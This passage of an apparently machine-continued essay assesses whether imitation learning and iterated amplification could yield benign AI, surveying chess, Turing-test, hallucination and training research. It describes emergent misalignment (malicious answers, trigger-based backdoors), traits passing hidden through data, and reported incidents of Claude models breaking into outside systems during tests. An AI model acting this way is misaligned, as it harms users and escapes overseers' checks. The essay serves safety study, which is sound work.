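| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

Together, these seemingly small differences are enough to identify a player. Given 100 games by an unknown player, McIlroy-Young and colleagues identified the player 98% of the time by checking which of the 400 models predicted the moves best. They did slightly better when they used only the player's serious mistakes. The models had therefore learned something specific to each person, including the mistakes that person makes. The result also shows that an exact copy would be hard to make, because a copy that played like a typical person of the right strength would be easy to tell from the original over 100 games.

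The models needed 5,000 games from each player, which take about 1,000 hours to play, and fewer than 1% of players on the site had played that many. In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) reduced the requirement to 20 games. They first trained a model on a varied set of people who had played a lot, then found the one who most resembled the new player and adjusted the model from there. Accuracy rose from 51.4% to 53.2%, about as much as earlier methods had gained from 5,000 games. This is encouraging for a scheme that can get examples from only a few trusted people, though a trusted person may not resemble anyone in the original training set.

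The strongest players are harder to copy. McIlroy-Young and colleagues' method did not bring the same gains for grandmasters. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) adapted Maia-2 to 16 leading players of the twentieth century, including Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov, a task close to Yudkowsky's example of imitating Shusaku. The adapted models predicted 45.5% of the players' moves on average, compared with 45.0% for the general model.

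Because match rates penalize natural variation, Sogliuzzo and colleagues also compared the overall pattern of moves, using a measure that is 0 when two patterns are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. Two sets of the same player's games differed by 0.046 on average. The general model differed from the player by 0.159 and the adapted model by 0.141. Adding a limited search reduced the difference to 0.101, although the match rate fell to 26.3%. The researchers caution that search may have smoothed out the pattern of moves without capturing the player's style. Even by this measure, the best copy differed from the player more than twice as much as the player's own games differed from each other.

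In chess, programs surpassed the best humans long before anyone could build a good copy of a top player, as Yudkowsky expected. The delay overstates how much harder copying is, because far more people worked on winning. Researchers have also started to copy human play in Go. According to *Matilda* (2026), the Go program KataGo now has a network that predicts human moves for a given strength and historical period.

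### Predicting text better than people do

Language models have also surpassed people at predicting text without becoming good copies of them. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) gives a fuller account of the token-guessing game, in which people were right 29% of the time. It puts GPT-3's accuracy at 56%, higher than the 49% in the first account. The gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens, so people may do worse partly because these models divide text into odd fragments.

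In a second game, 54 people saw two possible next tokens and judged how likely each was to be correct. From 1,640 judgments, Shlegeris and colleagues estimated that people predict text worse than GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters. The estimate is rough because some players found the scoring confusing and all players had only 11 confidence levels to choose from.

Getting better at predicting text can make a model less like a person. Psychologists have long used language models to study reading, since people read predictable words faster. Until about 2022, models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, show that this relationship has since reversed. The newest models assign high probability to words that surprise human readers.

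Oh and Linzen blame the models' memory. A typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion, 150,000 times as many. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a model predicts "Tupelo", which many readers don't know. Models can also recall exact words from thousands of words earlier, when a reader would have forgotten them. Oh and Linzen propose training models on less text and limiting their memory, which would make them worse at predicting text but better at modeling human readers.

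The result depends on what researchers measure. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) reports that larger models more closely match the answers people give when filling in the next word of a sentence, but that the closer match isn't necessarily a good one. Both results show that a low log loss on internet text doesn't guarantee a good copy of any particular mental process, but they are about readers, and a model that copies H has to match what H writes.

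### Fooling people and fooling detectors

Yudkowsky's strong Turing test, which he thought only a superhuman machine could pass, lasts at least as long as the work the copy is meant to do. Researchers have used much weaker tests. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 284 people for 1,023 games. In each game, a judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine simultaneously for five minutes, then decided which was the person.

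OpenAI's GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games when instructed to play a young, introverted person who uses slang and knows internet culture. Judges in those games picked it as the human far more often than they picked the actual human. It won 36% with only a brief instruction to seem human. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, won 23%.

Judges mostly made small talk. Only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. Some of the most accurate verdicts came from judges who noticed that one partner didn't know something any AI would know. A model therefore has to hide some of its abilities to pass, as Yudkowsky's argument implies for a machine with human abilities in addition to its own. But GPT-4.5 could pass without being smarter than every human on Earth, because five minutes of small talk requires only a few human abilities.

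Results also depend heavily on the setting. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) repeated the experiment in Finnish, where the researchers expected a model to have more trouble. Judges identified the partners correctly in 17 of 36 games, wrongly in 16, and were undecided in three. With so few games, the result can't rule out a moderate ability to tell the model from a human. Machines have more trouble passing as human in speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners classified spoken conversations correctly 73% of the time.

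Software may be able to detect AI-written text that people mistake for human writing. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) tested whether three AI systems could identify the human in each of 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's experiment. One system, GPTZero, is a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns typical of language models. The other two are general-purpose models that read the conversations as a person would.

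| Judge | Correct on all pairs | Correct when the machine had a persona |
|---|---|---|
| People in the original games | 54.6% | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 57.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% | 59.0% |
| GPTZero | 89.4% | about as often as without one |

The persona fooled people and, to a lesser extent, the general-purpose models, but it did not remove the statistical patterns that GPTZero detects. GPTZero was right only 59% of the time about ELIZA, though, which both general-purpose models identified every time. The three AI judges are also newer than the systems they were judging and may have been trained on text from them. Still, the conversations contained differences that most people missed. Yudkowsky's third kind of near-copy, one that human judges can't tell from a person, therefore exists but is far from exact.

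### Standing in for a particular person

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, asked nine models to reply to social media posts as particular users would. They compared these with real replies, including 20 from each of 250 X users and 492 Reddit users. A trained classifier could tell the machine replies from the human ones at least 85% of the time before they tuned the models' instructions and output, and 70% to 80% of the time afterward.

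The replies that were hardest to detect were less similar in meaning to what the user actually wrote. For iterated amplification, meaning matters more than style, because a copy of H that chose the right transit design in the wrong tone would still be useful. Most of the models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, but one with 70 billion was no more human-like.

Models predict people better when the people have to choose from a short list. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) describes Centaur, a language model trained on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than the theories psychologists had developed for those experiments. It models people in general, though it can adjust to someone's earlier choices in the same experiment.

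A "digital twin" is a model meant to answer as one particular person would. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered questions from a large American social survey. The model matched the people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.

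This comparison uses a person's own inconsistency as the ceiling, which addresses the problem that makes chess scores hard to interpret. By this standard, a two-hour interview is enough to copy someone's opinions fairly closely. But a survey question has only a few possible answers, and people with similar backgrounds often choose the same one. A copy has far more ways to differ from the person during a day of work on a difficult problem.

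### What AI could do by late 2026

None of these copies is close to exact, while AI has become superhuman at some of the hardest intellectual work. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had tried to prove since 1859. The month before, Anthropic described in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* how Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 software libraries, a kind of work that used to take experts years.

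AI had also become able to do real damage. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models access to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

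These incidents support Dai's view that AI can become dangerous before it can copy people accurately, because breaking into a computer mainly requires an understanding of software, and a model can do it without being a faithful copy of anyone. But the incidents were a long way from a takeover, the task Cohen thought would require a good model of human strategy. The models had also learned a great deal about people from text, so the incidents don't show how dangerous an AI could be without that knowledge.

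### From imitation to reward

Developers first trained the models behind these results to imitate human text, then trained them with reinforcement learning. It is hard to say exactly how much each stage contributes, because the second builds on the first. Chess allows the clearest comparison, since Leela learns entirely from games against itself and Maia entirely from human games. Leela plays far better than any person, but Maia is much better at predicting people's moves.

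*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) provides an unusually direct measurement of how much a language model can improve after it stops imitating people. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek took a model that had learned only to predict text and rewarded it for correct answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics, without first training it on worked solutions. Its average score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, so most of the final score on this test came after imitation had ended. But reward training works only if the model sometimes succeeds, and this model sometimes succeeded because it had already learned mathematics from people.

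Training by reward is well suited to mathematics, programming and breaking into computers because software can check the result, such as whether a proof is valid or a program passes its tests. The score doesn't depend on whether a person would have worked the same way, so the training does nothing to preserve a model's resemblance to humans.

Training after imitation can also make a model less like the people it learned from. Pagan and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions were easier to tell from people than versions trained only to predict text. Instruction training doesn't always use reinforcement learning, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of reward. Still, the versions developers sell as assistants may be a worse starting point for a copy of H.

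A developer who wanted to keep the safety advantages of imitation would have to leave out the reward stage, or use it only to bring the model closer to H. Either choice gives up gains like DeepSeek's, which competitors would keep. In 2022, Christiano gave even odds that AI trained to imitate human thought would be competitive. That now looks too high for pure imitation, at least on tasks that software can score. Amplification might recover some of the lost gains by letting many copies work together, but each answer would then cost more. By Christiano's standard, the whole scheme has to do this at less than ten times the cost of the alternative.

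### Rough copies came first

Yudkowsky was right that AI could gain superhuman abilities before it could copy humans faithfully. It surpassed humans at chess decades ago, and at mathematics while detectors could still tell a machine's small talk from a person's. AI that can break into companies already exists, so anyone who needs an exact copy of a person to begin iterated amplification can no longer begin before it arrives.

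Rough copies of humans, however, came before superhuman ability in language, because developers reached that ability through imitation. They had models that wrote like people before they had models that proved famous conjectures, and GPT-4.5 was passing for human in short conversations more than a year before the Riemann hypothesis was proved. Building these rough copies did not require a superintelligence. Christiano was therefore right to expect useful, roughly human-like systems without exact imitation, and Cohen was right to expect that learning to predict people and learning about the world would go together.

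Developers have had rough copies of humans to try iterated amplification with for years. If dangerous AI arrived before faithful copies, that would rule out the scheme only if safety requires copies much closer to the original than these. Match rates and Turing tests don't measure how close a copy must be for the scheme to be safe.

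## What errors learned imitators make and whether repeated copying adds to them

The safety of an inexact copy of H depends on what kinds of mistakes it makes and whether those mistakes grow when later copies learn from teams of earlier ones.

### Guessing what the original knew

When someone asks H for a friend's birthday, H remembers the date and gives it. A copy trained on H's messages learns to answer such questions with a specific date, but it may never have seen that friend's birthday. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

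Researchers call confident falsehoods like these hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues show that training a model to predict text produces them even if every statement in the text is true. Suppose H always gives the right birthday and the copy has no information about which day it is. The copy then minimizes its expected log loss, at 8.5 bits, by giving each of the 365 days the same probability. Putting any probability on "I don't know" raises the loss, because H never says that. So the copy names a day with H's confidence and is wrong 364 times out of 365. If H admits to not knowing one birthday in ten, the copy will say "I don't know" about one time in ten, however few birthdays it knows.

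Facts that appear only once in the training data indicate how many others are missing from it. If 20% of the birthday facts appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model trained only to predict text to hallucinate on at least 20% of them. This lower bound applies to calibrated models, whose probabilities roughly match how often things are true, and training on log loss pushes models toward calibration. A model can avoid these errors by saying "I don't know" whenever it is unsure, but then it predicts H less well.

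The theory behind this result treats hallucination purely as a failure to imitate. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the theory has no separate notion of truth, so a statement counts as a fact if it belongs to the text the model is meant to reproduce. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia.

Later training could teach a copy to admit ignorance, but developers often reward guessing instead. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that admits when it is unsure. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the instructions. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses nine, guessing raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 90% confident.

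Hallucination is a failure of competence, since a copy that hallucinates isn't pursuing anything H would object to. It can still do damage in iterated amplification, where H might base a transit plan on a cost figure that a helper invented. Splitting questions into smaller ones removes some of these errors. When Kalai and colleagues asked the DeepSeek model how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, while a newer model that spelled out the word correctly answered 1. But splitting a question can't recover a fact the copy has never seen, such as a person's birthday.

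### When bad examples change the whole model

Training a model to copy flawed work can also change how it behaves on unrelated tasks. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 answers to programming requests, each containing a security hole that the answer didn't mention. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave malicious answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. One answer advised a user who had had enough of their husband to consider hiring a hitman. The original GPT-4o gave no malicious answers, while GPT-4.1, a newer model, gave them about 50% of the time after the same kind of training.

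Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. To find the cause, they trained three comparison models: one on secure code, one to comply with harmful requests, and one on the same insecure code but with users who had asked for it, for example to teach a class. None of these models became malicious in the same way. The researchers suspect, much as Marks and colleagues do, that the model learns from the assistant's apparent intentions as well as from the code.

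This result counts against benign imitation. Ordinary copying, with no reward, produced a model that matched its examples well but behaved maliciously elsewhere. A developer who tested the model only on programming would have seen a good copy. Betley and colleagues found even higher rates of malicious answers when they started from a model trained only to predict text, though they advise caution about the exact figures because they had to put their questions inside computer code.

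The danger to a copy of H is smaller than these numbers suggest, because all 6,000 examples were bad. In a follow-up that Betley and colleagues describe, the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure, and further training on a small number of good examples notably reduced it. A careful person's honest mistakes would make up far less of the data. The risk is greater in later rounds, when the examples come from teams of copies and a flaw in one copy could spoil most of the answers on some subject.

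The malicious answers were also scattered and served no consistent goal, so the model was not the clever hidden optimizer Yudkowsky feared. A fault that appears in one answer out of five is easy to find. But Betley and colleagues also produced models that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, such as a certain word, and ordinary tests could easily miss that.

Researchers have had some success predicting and preventing the effect. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training helps predict how well aligned its answer will be afterwards. They also tried different training schedules, but none taught the narrow task equally well while leaving the model clearly better behaved in general. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) mentions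 a more promising approach, which adds a KL-divergence term to the training loss to discourage broad misalignment.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Models can also pick up traits from data that shows no sign of them. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment, which works like this:

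1. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers throw out every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They train a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

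The student often outputs "cat", although it learned only from the teacher's numbers. Cloud and colleagues explained this with a theorem. If the student and teacher start from the same weights, a small enough step toward imitating the teacher on any data cannot move the student further from the teacher, as measured by the objective that gave the teacher its trait. Learning to produce the teacher's numbers therefore tends to make the student's other behavior more like the teacher's.

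Harmful traits may pass to an imitator in a similar way. Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be evil, had it continue number sequences, and removed the instruction from the data. A model trained on the sequences gave malicious answers, especially when the questions were formatted like the training data. This is weaker evidence of a hidden channel, because the sequences often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

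A student model can also gain an ability from a teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the teacher counted letters with 97.6% accuracy. A student built from the same model became better at counting letters by learning from such answers, though it remained far below the teacher's level. A student built from a different model, Nemotron, did not benefit, scoring 9.5% compared with 9.3% for a student whose teacher had no special skill.

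This agrees with Cloud and colleagues' finding that the teacher and student need a common starting point. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise reports that preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not pass between two model families, Qwen and OLMo, in either direction. However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of trials with smaller models and found weak transfer even between models that started from different weights. They compared each student with control students that had learned from an unbiased model's numbers:

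| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Not even the architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

The rise is in the probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal. The percentages depend on the training settings the researchers tried, but sharing a whole model clearly has the largest effect. Sharing starting weights also has a large effect but isn't necessary.

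Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Most experiments use LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small add-on. Nief and colleagues found that the effect peaks at a certain add-on size and disappears when they train all the weights. Tang and colleagues did see the effect when training all the weights, though in a model with only 160 million parameters. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on the instructions a model receives before each conversation. One student named wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it named them in 50% of its answers under the instructions used in training, but in only 13% with no instructions.

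Subliminal learning is unlikely to matter when A[1] copies H, because a person and a network have no weights in common. It could matter from the second round onward, because developers would probably build A[1] and A[2] from the same starting model, and A[2] learns from answers that copies of A[1] helped to write. A trait that A[1] has and H lacks could then reach A[2] through answers that a human inspector has read and found harmless.

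This is therefore a problem for benign imitation, at least if the trait is harmful. Developers could weaken the transmission by starting each round from a different model. It might also help to have H, rather than the human predictor, write the team's final answers, but these experiments don't measure how much H would filter out, because the text went straight from teacher to student.

### How one mistake leads to another

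A day's work has many steps, and a copy that makes an early mistake has to continue from a situation H would not have created. Suppose it confuses metres with feet in the third line of a tunnel estimate. H's estimates never contain this mistake, so the copy has no examples of H noticing and correcting it, and every later line may be wrong too.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this problem in 2010. As Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, explain, the damage can grow with the square of the task's length when a learner simply copies an expert's recorded decisions. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each of T steps. If the copy never recovers, a mistake at the first step spoils T steps, a mistake at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. As long as mistakes are rare, the expected number of spoiled steps is about

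ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ ε · T² / 2

If a copy makes one mistake in 10,000 steps on average and never recovers from it, a task of 100 steps has about 0.5 spoiled steps on average, and a task of 1,000 steps has about 48. Making the task ten times longer therefore spoils almost a hundred times as many steps. If the copy could recover at once, the averages would be 0.01 and 0.1.

The standard remedy is to let the copy act and then ask the expert what to do in the situations it reaches. If wrong steps are usually recoverable, the damage then grows only in proportion to the task's length. Iterated amplification does something similar, since H works with the current model in each round. Christiano and colleagues also kept retraining the human predictor because the model's answers kept changing.

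Foster and colleagues showed that copying from records can work much better than the classic result suggests when the learner trains on log loss, a single model handles every step, and the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. Under these assumptions, the damage from errors grows only in proportion to the length of the task. If the total score at stake is fixed, the damage does not depend on length. Longer records give more chances to detect a faulty model, which makes up for the extra damage that each fault can do. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the copies worse relative to the expert. Experiments with generated text gave similar but less clear results.

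A copy of H doesn't meet all of these conditions. People vary their answers, and Foster and colleagues prove that when an expert does this, error growth with the square of the length can be unavoidable unless wrong steps are usually recoverable. Most of their results also assume realizability, which here means the network can represent H's way of working exactly. Even where the guarantees hold, they mainly concern competence because they limit the average loss in performance, and a copy that gives one harmful answer in a million could easily meet them.

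### Twenty rounds and three votes

Christiano's induction requires every round to keep the model benign. If each round does so with probability 0.99, and a model that has become malign never recovers, the chance of still having a benign model after twenty rounds is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

To bring this up to 99%, each round would have to succeed with a probability of about 0.9995.

Christiano proposed to counter such losses with what he called reliability amplification, which combines several copies that usually work into a system that works more often. The simplest version is a majority vote. If three copies each get 10% of questions wrong, independently of each other, the majority is wrong with probability

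3 · 0.1² · 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%. If three such groups then vote, the error rate drops to 0.23%, at nine times the cost of asking one copy. But voting does nothing about errors that all the copies share:

| How the errors occur | One copy | Vote of three copies | Vote of three such groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 10% | 2.8% | 0.23% |
| All copies fail together on 1% of questions, otherwise independent | 10% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
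| All shared | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the middle row, more layers of voting would bring the error rate closer to 1% but never below it. Voting increases errors on questions that most copies get wrong. If each copy is wrong 60% of the time and the wrong copies all give the same answer, the majority is wrong 65% of the time.

The DeepSeek model hallucinated three different birthdays for Kalai, so a vote would have produced no majority and warned the developers that the answers were unreliable. Its counts of the letter D were always 2 or 3, so a vote would probably have confirmed a wrong answer. A harmful trait that all the copies learned from a common teacher would also be a shared error.

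Majority voting also works only when answers can match. Three good transit plans may have little in common, so Christiano suggested that the copies first talk, then each propose an action and mark every proposal they approve of. The system picks one of the proposals with the most approvals. If one copy is malign, the group is still more reliable than a single copy as long as the other two are slightly better than chance at recognising good proposals.

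He saw several ways this could fail. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks at random. If copies with different good answers can't agree, nothing singles out the bad answer, and the error rate stays at 1%. A malign copy that is much cleverer than the others could steer them toward failures they can't foresee. In a long task, the copies also have to agree on a shared plan, so that the rest can continue if the copy that proposed it turns out to be malign.

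Amplification makes errors more common and voting makes them rarer, so the outcome depends on the starting rate. Suppose a team consists of three helpers and a model standing in for H, all with the same independent failure rate, and a single failure spoils the team's answer. Three such teams then vote:

| Failure rate of each member | Failure rate of one team | Failure rate after the vote |
|---|---|---|
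| 10% | 34% | 27% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 0.45% |

Copies become less reliable with every round if their starting error rate is above about 2.4% (10%, for example), and more reliable if it is below that (1%, for example). Christiano hoped for this kind of result when he argued that a low enough starting rate would let both capability and reliability rise. But the calculation holds only if errors are independent, and it leaves out any new errors from distillation.

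### The loop on simple puzzles

The 2018 experiment by Christiano and colleagues provides some evidence of how errors behave when the whole loop runs. In one of its five puzzles, the model receives a table that moves each of 64 items to a new position, and has to work out where an item ends up after the table is applied up to 63 times. The hand-written program that played H split such questions in half. For example, it split a question about 20 applications into two questions about 10, with the second starting from the answer to the first. Questions about a single application went directly to the table and always got the right answer. The human predictor, which replaced the program for most of the training, had access only to the questions and answers, not the whole table.

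Errors accumulated, but only a little. The model was always less accurate than the team it was copying. Teams answering questions at one level of difficulty were slightly less accurate than the model at the level below, because a team needs several correct sub-answers. Christiano and colleagues did not observe the collapse that would follow from simple addition if every team needed two correct sub-answers and each new copy added one percentage point of error. The error rate would then be 1% on the first level, 3% on the second and 31% on the fifth.

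One likely reason is that the model kept training on easy and hard questions together. As its answers to easy questions improved, the teams produced better training data for the hard ones, so early mistakes did not become permanent. Christiano and colleagues also made the puzzles larger only after the model reached 85% accuracy, and they used an average of its recent versions as the helper. When sub-answers contradicted each other, the program could return a question mark instead of passing on a wrong answer.

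The puzzles were too simple to settle the dispute with Yudkowsky. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the experiments don't show whether people can split up real tasks or whether a model could learn the messy ways they would do it. Every question had a correct answer that software could calculate, so the model had no human values to learn or get wrong. The small network also started out answering at random, with none of the characters that a language model absorbs from human text. The experiments show that a model can stay competent through repeated copying in a simple setting, but they could not have revealed a loss of benign aims.

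### Repeated copying in language models

More recent experiments test repeated copying in language models, though without a human or the amplification step. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave each model one of seven traits, including flattery, contempt for people and superstitious optimism. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on each model's output, then trained the next fresh copy on that copy's output. A separate model scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100.

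The traits mostly stayed the same or faded. A trait grew by 15 points or more in only 12 of the 270 trials in which the models learned from whole documents. Small changes to the amount of data could turn growth into decay. Growth also tended to ruin the writing, and one model with a superstitious trait ended up repeating lucky emojis. With more data, the traits held steady, in some runs for at least 20 rounds.

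Training on preferences had a different effect. Roe and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. The traits reliably grew when they kept training the same model to favour its latest answers over the original model's, but the growth mostly disappeared when they restarted from the original model in each round.

These results support Christiano's view that misalignment comes from particular optimization pressures, since copying alone rarely strengthened a trait, while continued training on preferences often did. They also give developers a reason to restart from the original model in each round. The 2018 version of iterated amplification trains one model continuously, so it lacks this protection. But a malign trait is a problem even if it never grows, because it can last through every round.

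Repeated copying can also damage competence. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes model collapse, in which quality declines over several rounds of training on model-written text, and distinguishes it from subliminal learning, which need not lower quality. Mixing in human data helps prevent collapse. Iterated amplification collects some human data from H in each round, but far less once the human predictor does most of H's work.

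Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed a subliminal trait through ten rounds of copying. They trained three teachers to favour owls, had them continue number sequences, and kept only answers made up of digits and punctuation. Each new model was a fresh copy of the original, trained on its predecessor's numbers. The teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The first students did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%, while the original model never did in 300 answers. The exact rates may not be typical, because the researchers chose two of the three teachers because they produced many usable number sequences.

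The trait also persisted in the students' internal activity when it no longer appeared in their answers. When Vo and colleagues removed the standing instructions used in training, the tenth-round students didn't mention owls in any of 180 answers, but their internal activity was still shifted in the teachers' direction on every question. When the researchers added the students' shift to the original model's activity, still without the instructions, that model began to mention owls in 18.9% of its answers.

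This supports Christiano's plan to look inside models rather than rely on their answers, but it also shows how hard that could be. Vo and colleagues could measure the shift because they had the owl-loving teachers to compare with. A similar test built without the teachers became much less informative by the tenth round, even though the researchers knew to look for owls. Overseers checking a copy of H would not know which trait to look for.
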